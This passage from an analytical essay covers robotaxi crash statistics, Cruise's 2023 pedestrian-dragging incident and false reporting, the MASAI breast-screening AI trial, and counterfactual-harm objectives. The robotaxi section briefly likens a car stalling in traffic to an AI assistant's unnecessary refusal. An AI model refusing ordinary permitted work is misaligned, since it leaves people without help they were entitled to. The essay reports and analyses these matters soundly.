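| Drivers of the newest cars | 86% lower | 90% lower |

The stricter baseline hardly changes the result. The percentages imply that drivers of newer cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims and about 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Automatic braking could plausibly account for differences of this size. According to Waymo, it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes, so by itself it would prevent about one crash in eight.

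Insurance claims have a different bias from police reports. A driver hit by someone else usually claims against the other driver, so these figures are a better measure of crashes for which Waymo might be liable than of all crashes involving its cars. Because the two sources are so different, their agreement is better evidence than either alone.

### An attentive driver in the same conflict

Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than people doesn't make a robotaxi "safe", because the average for human drivers includes drunk, tired and distracted ones. They treat how well people drive on average and how well a person *could* drive as separate, legitimate questions.

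*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that Waymo wanted to compare its cars with a "nominal safe driver", since beating drivers at their worst would be too easy. A crash rate for such drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo therefore simulates an attentive driver in the same dangerous situation as its car and compares the outcomes.

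Waymo's established model, NIEON, represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict and mainly estimates when such a driver would react. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a more complete model, the Reference Driver (ReD), along with a *Nature Communications* paper written with researchers at Delft University of Technology. ReD also simulates what the driver does next, such as braking, swerving or both.

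The preprint by Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describes how the model works. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to keep unwelcome surprises to a minimum. At each moment, the simulation goes through these steps:

1. It estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast its image is growing. Very slow growth is undetectable, so the simulated driver is late to notice a distant car braking.
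2. It predicts several paths that the other vehicle might take. Most of these obey the rules of the road until that vehicle starts to break them.
3. It measures how badly the driver's current plan fits the situation and adds this to a running total. The driver makes a new plan only when the total reaches a threshold, which produces a realistic delay.
4. It compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best. A good plan avoids a collision or makes it less severe, leaves a safety margin, stays in the lane and avoids harsh braking. Human limits apply, such as the 0.2 seconds needed to move a foot between pedals.

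The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further changes on a third, in which a car turning right at a junction fails to give way. They report that the model closely reproduced when people reacted and what they did. This is better evidence for the model than a good fit to the first two situations, but three kinds of conflict are a small part of city driving.

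Four of the seven researchers worked for Waymo, so the company helped write the standard it will use to judge its own cars. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use and says it is working with regulators and standards bodies. The announcement is evidence about the quality of the benchmark, but it gives no results for Waymo's cars, so it doesn't show whether they meet it.

The verdict on a robotaxi can depend on whether it is compared with average or attentive drivers. If it crashed in 8 of 100 simulated conflicts, it would be better than average drivers who crashed in 15 but worse than attentive drivers who crashed in 5. A test that starts when a conflict begins also doesn't measure how well a car avoids conflicts. Waymo says ReD can model a driver who anticipates risks early, which would help with this. Crash rates already reflect conflict avoidance, because a conflict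 that never happens can't add a crash.

### Judging each crash separately

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) describes a proposal for deciding liability from Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety. A court would ask whether an attentive and unimpaired "reasonable human driver" could have dealt with the situation. The company would not be liable if the car reduced the risk as such a driver would have.

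One objection to relying on averages is that a low crash rate would not excuse a crash that a reasonable driver would have avoided. In the IIHS study, Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 crashes. At the human rate, the same mileage would have produced about 203 crashes, so by this comparison Waymo prevented about 139. Someone hurt in one of the 10 could still object if a careful driver would have prevented it. Such crashes resemble the counterfactual misses in cancer screening, where a decision made with AI is wrong but would have been right without it.

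Chen and Shladover reply that it is unclear how anyone would apply Koopman's test. Models such as ReD partly address this by giving a repeatable estimate of what an attentive driver would have done, but a court would also have to accept the model and its reconstruction of the crash. Waymo responds to a related objection by arguing that waiting for perfect technology would do more harm. It cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which deploying cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

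Both positions can be right because they concern different decisions. Whether to allow a service depends mostly on the total harm with and without it, while who should pay for a particular crash depends on what the car should have done. If regulators considered only average harm, a company with a good record would have little reason to fix a rare but obvious fault. But they might ban a service that prevented many more injuries than it caused if they considered only whether the car did what a reasonable driver would have done in each crash.

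### Cars that block the road

A robotaxi can also fail by stopping. When its software cannot determine what to do, the car may wait in a traffic lane and delay other drivers or block a fire engine. This resembles an assistant's unnecessary refusal, because making the car more cautious may reduce crashes but cause more obstructions.

Crash rates leave out most of this harm, because a car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything has not crashed. Waymo says its figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, but its comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, even if the car may have contributed. For example, a collision between two drivers swerving around a stalled robotaxi would not count against it. The exclusion is consistent with police data, which also leave out vehicles that were not touched, but it favours robotaxis if they stall in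 traffic more often than human drivers do.

A break-even ratio could account for both crashes and obstructions. In an invented example, a cautious setting produces 1.2 crashes and 30 obstructions per million miles, and a bolder one produces 1.5 crashes and 6 obstructions. The cautious setting has 0.3 fewer crashes but 24 more obstructions, so it is better if an average crash is more than 80 times as bad as an average obstruction.

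Averages are especially unhelpful here because crashes and stops both vary widely in how much harm they do. Of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes, 43 had no reported injuries. A car that stops for two minutes on an empty street does almost no harm, while one that delays an ambulance could do more than most crashes. A useful record would therefore include how long each car was stopped, what it blocked and whether it delayed an emergency vehicle. A fair comparison would need the same information about human drivers, since they also double-park and their cars break down.

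Regulators have acted on such concerns without combining them into a score. Before the crash that led to its suspension, Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, had an incident involving a fire engine with its siren and lights on. InsideEVs reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by asking Cruise to halve the number of cars it had on the road.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

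At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. KTVU's *Cruise fined $500,000 for filing false report about driverless car dragging pedestrian* (2024) reports that she was crossing against a red light and that the other driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped.

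The car then tried to pull over. It had not detected that the woman was underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph, before stopping again.

The next day, Cruise met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video the officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise told them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test cars without a driver. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The company stopped all driverless operations that month.

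Cruise disputed the DMV's account. In a statement quoted by GCN (2023), it said it had "proactively" shared information with regulators, including the full video. It also said its car had reacted to the woman within 460 milliseconds, "faster than most human drivers".

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In January 2024, Cruise reported the firm's finding that staff had played or tried to play the full 45-second video in meetings with officials, but that transmission problems had stopped some officials from seeing the dragging. Staff never mentioned the dragging. Michigan Public (2024) reports that the firm did not conclude that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators, but criticised its poor leadership and "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

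NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for reports that left out the dragging, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The company agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on a charge while a company meets certain conditions. The agreement lasts three years, according to Claims Journal (2024).

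### Did one visible error outweigh good statistics?

Teoh and colleagues describe the Cruise crash as one of two that were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down a self-driving programme. The DMV's reasons and Cruise's record both make it doubtful that people overreacted to one shocking event and ignored a good safety record.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit to carry the public because of the company's conduct as well as the car's error. It said that the cars were not safe for the public to use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the second movement. It added that this omission made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. Quinn Emanuel's findings complicate the claim about the video, but they support the claim that Cruise did not tell officials about the dragging.

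The first ground rested on the crash, which the DMV treated as evidence of how other Cruise cars might behave. California DMV (2023) explained in a companion order that the cars in Cruise's testing programme might have the same problem, even though the car in the crash operated under a different permit. This inference is sensible when many cars run the same software, whereas one person driving on with a pedestrian under the car tells us little about other drivers. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after a collision, so the same mistake could happen again whenever a car failed to detect someone underneath it.

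The crash also combined two failures that need different baselines. A human driver caused the first impact, and a person in the Cruise car's place might well have hit the woman too, which is why Cruise mentioned its car's reaction time of 460 milliseconds. But that reaction time is irrelevant to the car driving on afterwards, which an attentive driver who had just run over someone would be unlikely to do. A failure count includes one crash whether or not the car dragged her.

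At first, the public could see that a robotaxi had hit a pedestrian, a collision that was mostly another driver's fault. Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report describe Cruise's leaders as "fixated" on correcting the false story that their car had caused the accident. Cruise was responsible for the car dragging the pedestrian afterward, and had not told regulators about it.

Nor were Cruise's statistics clearly good. The company claimed 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in its first million driverless miles. Chen and Shladover counted 44 crashes in about 727,000 driverless miles in San Francisco between March 2022 and August 2023, or about 60.5 per million. How that compares with people depends on which ride-hail drivers are the baseline:

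| Human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco | Crashes per million miles | Cruise's rate in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Uber trips in 2020, from company reports | 15.5 | 3.9 times as high |
| University of Michigan study | 36.2 | 1.7 times as high |
| Virginia Tech study | 50.5 | 1.2 times as high |
| Combined estimate behind Cruise's claim | 64.9 | 7% lower |

Chen and Shladover criticise the combined estimate because it may have counted some human crashes twice and included too many from outside the intended area. Their Uber figure may undercount crashes, because Uber drivers may not report every minor collision, while Cruise had to report them all. The driverless cars also drove more at night, when there was less traffic. Chen and Shladover consider the sample too small to show whether the automated cars were more or less safe than human drivers.

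Waymo's rate in the same study was 14.1 crashes per million miles, slightly below Uber's. The difference in reporting rules applies to both robotaxi companies, so it can't explain why Cruise's rate was about four times Waymo's. The companies may have driven in different conditions, and Waymo's figure is based on only 14 crashes, but these numbers are no evidence that Cruise had an excellent record when regulators suspended it.

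No one can know whether the DMV would have suspended Cruise if the company had described the whole crash on 3 October. The DMV had chosen a milder response before, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after an incident with a fire engine, but that is weak evidence of how it would have responded to a car dragging a pedestrian.

Smart Cities Dive reports that after the IIHS study came out in 2026, the head of an association of state highway safety officials said people should judge these technologies by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". That is good advice about Waymo's crash rate, but it fits Cruise less well, because the data come from the companies' own reports and Cruise had left the most important part of a crash out of its report. Even in the reports that IIHS used, companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the crash descriptions, and sometimes the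 whole text. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to forbid complete redactions and to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, including whether a human driver was supervising.

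## AI in breast cancer screening: patients' outcomes and blame for errors

The Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned participants to breast cancer screening with or without AI, so its comparison needs far fewer adjustments than one between robotaxis and human drivers. Its results favour AI. But clinics could still have a reason to avoid AI if they get more blame for missing a cancer with it than without it.

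### The MASAI trial

In breast screening, radiologists look for signs of cancer in X-rays of women who mostly have no symptoms, and recall some of them for further tests. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each examination. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared this double reading with a procedure that used AI. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 80 to one of the two between April 2021 and December 2022.

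In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to read the images before switching on the system's marks on suspicious areas. They were also told to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They often overruled the system, recalling only 38.9% of that group.

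The trial therefore compared two ways of organising the work, and in both a radiologist read every examination. It doesn't show how well AI would do alone.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
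| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings, with only seven more false positives. In an earlier safety check of about 80,000 women, the increase in cancers found was 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the system and perhaps came to trust it more. Greater trust could also make radiologists more likely to accept a low score for a woman who has cancer, and counting the cancers found doesn't show whether this happened.

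### Cancers that appear between screenings

A count of cancers found at screening leaves out every woman whom the radiologists wrongly cleared. Many of those women learn they have cancer only when they notice a lump or another symptom. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due.

A policy can find more cancers and still miss more of the dangerous ones. In an invented example, two groups of women each have 400 dangerous cancers. Standard reading finds 250 of them in one group. In the other, a new system finds 240, plus 90 cancers that would never have caused harm. The new system finds more cancers in total, 330 compared with 250, but misses 160 dangerous ones instead of 150. Counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, would reveal this difference because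 many of the missed dangerous cancers cause symptoms and the harmless ones don't.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure as "non-inferior", or not meaningfully worse, if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result narrowly met that criterion, since the upper end of the interval was an 18% increase.

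The trial doesn't establish that AI screening reduces interval cancers. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of almost a fifth, though some coverage, including Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, reported a 12% reduction. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but they come from the same small number of cases.

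Many interval cancers are not mistakes, because the tumour was invisible or absent at the screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme and found visible signs in only 31%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 cases and classified 17% as clear misses and another 22% as having small but significant signs. Better reading can therefore prevent only some interval cancers, which makes an improvement harder to detect in the total. The MASAI rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. If only 31% of the 93 were visible at screening, about 29 were avoidable, and 11 fewer cancers would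 be more than a third of those.

The interval cancer rate also leaves out some missed cancers. A slow-growing tumour that radiologists miss may cause no symptoms before the next screening detects it. In a Dutch study, *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women*, such tumours made up 62% of delayed diagnoses. The missed cancers that appeared between screenings had the worst survival, so the interval cancer rate probably still includes the most dangerous delays.

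The interval cancer rate also depends on who attends screening and how often. Tabár, Faberberg and colleagues (1987), in *What is the optimum interval between mammographic screening examinations?*, compared it with the cancer rate among women not offered screening. For women over 50, the interval cancer rate stayed low for two years, then rose to nearly half the unscreened rate in the third. For women in their forties, it was nearly 40% of the unscreened rate in the first year and nearly 70% in the second. A programme that screens younger women or waits longer between screenings would therefore have more interval cancers even if its radiologists were just as good. In MASAI, randomisation made the two groups alike in age, so age can't explain the difference between them.

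### Overdiagnosis

The harmless cancers in the invented example are cases of overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. Nobody can tell which women have these cancers, so doctors treat them like other patients. These women go through surgery and worry for no benefit, while the screening programme records each case as a success.

Overdiagnosis also improves sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds. Gommers and colleagues calculated it by dividing the cancers found at screening by those plus the interval cancers:

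AI-supported reading: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

standard double reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. But doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. The AI group had 76 more at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards, a net difference of 65. Some of this difference may be due to tumours in the standard group that the next screening will find. Some of the extra cancers in the AI group may be overdiagnosed, and chance could also account for part of the gap. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, sensitivity for the remaining cancers in the AI group would be 273/355, or 76.9%, and more than half of the improvement in sensitivity would disappear.

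After the trial's first results, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that fears of overdiagnosis would lessen if the cancers in the two groups had similar grades and subtypes. The later data are partly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Radiologists found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, with AI and 6 without. The other 23 extra cancers were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues emphasise that none of the increase was in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ (the main in situ type), which is the grade most associated with overdiagnosis.

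However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were also of the lowest grade. Radiologists found 51% more in situ cancers with AI, but sensitivity for them did not improve. According to Allegretto, it was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without. Those percentages imply 7 in situ interval cancers in the AI group and 4 in the other, so finding more in situ cancers at screening did not leave fewer to appear later. These numbers are too small for a firm conclusion.

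In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible for many of them, but we can't tell how many from their size and type. The next screening round will be better evidence. If AI only found the extra cancers earlier, the number found in the standard group should catch up over time, but if they were overdiagnosed, most of the gap should remain. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next round and is already checking which interval cancers were visible in retrospect.

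### Net benefit

Net benefit combines cancers found and false positives in one score. Let p be the risk of cancer at which a doctor would be indifferent between recalling a woman and not recalling her. At that risk the expected good and harm of a recall are equal, so, as with the threshold for refusing a request, a false positive does p/(1 − p) times as much harm as finding a cancer does good. If each true positive counts as 1, then with TP true positives and FP false positives among N women screened,

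net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

A doctor who recalls women once their risk of cancer reaches 5% treats the harm of a false positive as 1/19 of the benefit of finding a cancer. Choosing p therefore requires considering what a false positive involves. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, lists anxiety, uncertainty and unnecessary invasive procedures.

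Applied to MASAI, the formula gives these results per 1,000 women screened:

| Risk at which one would recall (p) | Cost of a false positive | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1/49 | 4.66 | 6.08 |
| 5% | 1/19 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 3.35 | 4.76 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 1.34 | 2.73 |

At every threshold in the table, the benefit of adding AI is equivalent to finding about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with no more false positives. The choice of p hardly affects the comparison because the false positive rates are almost the same. Standard reading would be better only if the harm of a false positive were about 17 times the benefit of finding a cancer, which is implausible.

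The conclusion is also fairly robust to chance. The confidence intervals include increases as small as 9% in cancers found and as large as 11% in false positives. Even in the unlikely case that both were true, AI would be better for anyone whose threshold for recalling a woman is a cancer risk below about 22%.

Other studies had similar results. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, with AI-assisted reading, Denmark's programme found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, up from 7.0, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Both kinds of result improved, so AI would have a higher net benefit at any p. But these studies were not randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists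 could explain some of the improvement.

Overdiagnosis is a bigger problem for the calculation than the choice of p, because the formula counts every cancer found as a benefit. Suppose that a share q of the extra cancers is overdiagnosed, and that each of these does h times as much harm as finding a dangerous cancer does good. Ignoring the few extra false positives, AI is better when

(1 − q) − qh > 0, or q < 1/(1 + h)

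If an overdiagnosis does as much harm as a useful diagnosis does good, AI remains better as long as fewer than half of the extra cancers are overdiagnosed. If it does half as much harm, the limit is two-thirds. In the worst case, all 65 unexplained cancers among the 76 extra ones were overdiagnosed, and only the other 11 diagnoses were useful. AI would then be better only if an overdiagnosis did less than about a sixth as much harm as a useful diagnosis did good.

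The formula also leaves out the 48,444 readings that the radiologists did not have to do. The value of avoiding them depends on what radiologists do with the time saved and on the price of the AI system.

None of these results measure deaths. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes. The trial also used one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, and took place only in Sweden, which recalls few women by international standards. England began a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

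### Misses and hits that depend on AI

MASAI can show how many more cancers radiologists found with AI, but not which women would have had a different result without it. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, which could mean that AI prevented 11 and caused none, or that it prevented 40 and caused 29. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers in the AI group and 40 in the standard group, which hints that some cancers may be harder to find with AI, but the difference could easily be chance.

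Lehner and Yeo (2025), of the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, focus on these individual differences in *When is using AI the rational choice?* They define a counterfactual miss as a wrong decision made with AI that the same person would have got right without it, and a counterfactual hit as a right decision that the person would otherwise have got wrong. Either can involve a cancer or a false alarm.

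They argue that clinics lose more from counterfactual misses than they gain from counterfactual hits. When a clinic misses a cancer, it often reviews the case. If the reviewers conclude that the doctor would have found the cancer without AI, she appears to have let a machine make a judgement that medical ethics requires her to make herself. If a lawsuit follows, the review makes it hard to defend against. Clinics rarely review correct diagnoses, so they seldom learn when AI has found a cancer the doctor would have missed.

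### A worked example with invented numbers

Lehner and Yeo illustrate this with a model of a clinic that uses AI to help read scans. Every number in it is illustrative. In the model, 20% of patients have cancer, and results with and without AI are as follows:

| Illustrative result | With AI | Without AI | Value to the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found | 16% | 14.5% | 2 |
| Cancer missed | 4% | 5.5% | −10 |
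| False alarm | 16% | 18% | −1 |
| Correct all-clear | 64% | 62% | 1 |

With AI, sensitivity rises from 72.5% to 80%, and specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, rises from 77.5% to 80%. Multiplying each share by its value gives the expected value of the outcomes:

with AI: (0.16 × 2) − (0.04 × 10) − (0.16 × 1) + (0.64 × 1) = 0.40

without AI: (0.145 × 2) − (0.055 × 10) − (0.18 × 1) + (0.62 × 1) = 0.18

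So far AI more than doubles the score. Lehner and Yeo then add what the clinic gains or loses when someone discovers that AI changed the decision. They multiply the share of patients by the extra value and by the probability of discovery:

| Illustrative effect of AI | Share of patients | Extra value to the clinic | Chance of discovery | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a cancer the doctor would have missed | 2.5% | 5 | 1% | 0.00125 |
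| Leads the doctor to miss a cancer | 1% | −30 | 80% | −0.24 |
| Prevents a false alarm | 9% | 5 | 1% | 0.0045 |
| Causes a false alarm | 7% | −2 | 10% | −0.014 |
| Total | | | | −0.24825 |

The clinic's expected value with AI is therefore 0.40 − 0.24825 = 0.15175, about 16% less than the 0.18 without AI. Nearly all of the loss comes from the 1% of patients whose cancers the doctor misses because of AI. The 2.5% whose cancers she finds because of it barely affect the total.

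The result is sensitive to the invented numbers, including ones that don't affect any patient's diagnosis. If the extra penalty for a discovered miss were 26 instead of 30, the clinic would score slightly higher with AI than without it. If the clinic reviewed the cancers it found as thoroughly as those it missed, so that it discovered 80% of both, its score with AI would rise to about 0.25.

The model's numbers also differ greatly from those in screening. In MASAI, less than 1% of women were diagnosed with cancer, compared with 20% of patients in the model. In the model, doctors miss 10 cancers per 1,000 patients because of AI, more than six times the rate of all interval cancers in MASAI's AI group. The model shows that a clinic and its patients can have opposite interests, but it doesn't show that they do in breast screening.

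It also measures patients' benefit by the clinic's values. Lehner and Yeo justify the −10 for a missed cancer mainly by the cost of malpractice claims, but a patient would probably consider a missed cancer far more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. AI reduces both failures in the model, so patients would benefit whatever the exact values.

### How an evaluator should treat the extra cost

Whether the extra −30 belongs in a score depends on what the cost represents and what the evaluator wants to know.

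Lehner and Yeo mostly use the clinic's own score to predict whether clinics will adopt AI and keep using it. This is a good reason to calculate the score, because a tool can't help patients if nobody uses it, and a developer who considers only accuracy may be surprised when clinics turn it down. The prediction can also improve the design. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, doctors accepted the AI's verdict whenever it was confident, and the outcome score was at best 0.078 higher than for doctors working alone. The clinic's own score was lower than without AI because of the missed cancers. When doctors accepted only confident findings of cancer and read all the other scans themselves, the outcome score rose by 0.066, and the clinic's own score rose too. Giving up about 15% of the gain in outcomes could be worthwhile if clinics would otherwise reject the tool.

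The model lacks the data needed to make predictions, though. Some screening programmes already use AI, which suggests that fear of blame doesn't always prevent its use. Lehner and Yeo's opening example, the Cruise crash, is weak support because the company was suspended partly for failing to tell officials that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Reviewers' mistakes could make the clinic's problem worse than the model assumes. Hindsight bias makes errors look more avoidable than they were, so reviewers may blame AI for cancers that the doctor would have missed anyway. Such cases make up 3% of patients in the model. If reviewers wrongly blamed AI for a tenth of them, with the same penalty and chance of discovery, the clinic's score would fall by another 0.072, to about 0.08.

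A miss by AI could also do extra harm by reducing patients' trust. Women may reasonably care about how a decision was made as well as whether it was right, and a widely reported miss could make some stop attending screening. Cancers would then go undetected because of AI, even if the system read every scan well. An evaluator should count that harm, but measure it by patients' health rather than the clinic's legal costs.

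In the MASAI trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with standard reading. As a rough estimate, distrust of AI would have to reduce attendance by about 22% before screening with AI found fewer cancers than standard reading, or by about 8% if AI's true effect were at the bottom of the confidence interval. Both figures assume that the women who stayed away had the same risk as the others and that all the extra cancers were worth finding. Only 172 of the 106,106 women in the trial (0.2%) opted out. This is mild evidence against widespread distrust, although women had to read the study information to learn that AI was involved, and the opt-out rate can't show how they would react to a publicised miss.

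The case for excluding the clinic's extra cost is that a missed cancer does the same harm whatever caused it. In the model, out of every 1,000 patients, AI leads doctors to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found. A score that counts the 10 heavily because reviewers notice them, and almost ignores the 25 because nobody does, has the same bias as a score based on complaints. Compensation is also mostly a transfer from the clinic to the patient. If a health authority included the clinic's extra cost in its verdict, it would reject a policy that leaves 15 fewer cancers undiagnosed per 1,000 patients.

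The threat of blame does give clinics a reason to investigate misses and demand that developers fix them. The 10 patients are also different people from the 25, and a total doesn't show whether helping one group justifies harming another. But neither point supports a figure of −30, which depends on how likely a clinic is to be caught and how much it would have to pay.

A health authority deciding whether AI is good for patients should therefore leave the clinic's liability out of the score and include lost trust only as far as it can measure the effect on attendance. It should still estimate the liability separately, because it can act to reduce it. Lehner and Yeo suggest making clinicians responsible for a sound decision process, whether or not they make the final decision. If such a rule halved the extra cost of a discovered miss in their model, the clinic's score would be about 0.27 with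 AI, compared with 0.18 without it. The clinic would then no longer have a reason to reject a tool that helps its patients.

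## Treatments with equal recovery rates and unequal harm

Two treatments can have the same recovery rate even if one kills patients who would have lived without it. The recovery rate doesn't show these deaths, just as the number of cancers found in breast screening doesn't show counterfactual misses. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes a score that accounts for such deaths.

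Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have an 80% recovery rate.

To work out whom each treatment harms, Richens and colleagues assume that three independent traits decide what happens to a patient. Half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to Treatment 2. This gives the following results per 100 patients:

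| What would happen to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Lives only if treated | 30 | 40 |
| Lives only if untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Dies with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |
| Total who recover when treated | 80 | 80 |

Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, 10 of whom would have died of the disease anyway and 10 of whom would have lived. It also saves 10 more patients than Treatment 1 does, so the two treatments have the same recovery rate.

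### Counterfactual harm and the harm-averse objective

Counterfactual harm is how much worse off people are than they would have been under some default action, such as no treatment. Let Y₁ be a patient's outcome under the action taken, Y₀ the outcome under the default, and U the value of an outcome to the patient. Then

expected harm: h = E[max(0, U(Y₀) − U(Y₁))]

expected benefit: b = E[max(0, U(Y₁) − U(Y₀))]

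Taking the maximum with zero keeps one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the share of patients who die with treatment but would have lived without it. This is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. The definition also applies once the outcome is known. A patient who died after taking Treatment 2 had a 50% chance of surviving untreated, so the expected harm in that case is 0.5.

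The gain in expected utility always equals b − h. It is 0.3 − 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for Treatment 2, so someone who maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

V = U − λh

Here λ is the decision-maker's harm aversion. If λ is 1, harm counts twice as much as an equal benefit. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so Treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is positive.

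Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another example from the same paper, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, although the trade could only help. Instead, it changes the size of the investment or cancels it, depending on how strongly it dislikes risk. A harm-averse assistant, whose default is to leave the investment alone, makes the trade if its harm aversion, λ, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, so a little harm aversion is not enough to make an agent cautious.

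### Objectives based only on actual outcomes

Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome that followed. Recovery rates are factual, as are the rewards that developers normally use in machine learning. An action is "strictly harmful" if another available action has at least as high an expected utility and does less harm.

They prove that for any factual objective, there is some change in how outcomes come about after which maximising that objective can lead to a strictly harmful action, even if the developer then retrains the system. The theorem applies when there are at least three actions, including the default, and the best result of each would be better than the worst result of the others.

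A simplified version of the proof uses two drugs, A and B, that both have a recovery rate of 80%. Drug A kills 10 patients in 100 who would have lived untreated. Drug B kills no such patients in one possible world and 20 in another, with the same recovery rate in both. A factual score uses the same data in both worlds, so it must rank the drugs the same way. That ranking is wrong in one of them, because B is less harmful than A in the first world and more harmful in the second.

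In the original example, a developer could fix this by scoring a death after Treatment 2 as worse than a death after Treatment 1. But if Treatment 1 later became the more dangerous drug, that scoring would favor the more dangerous drug.

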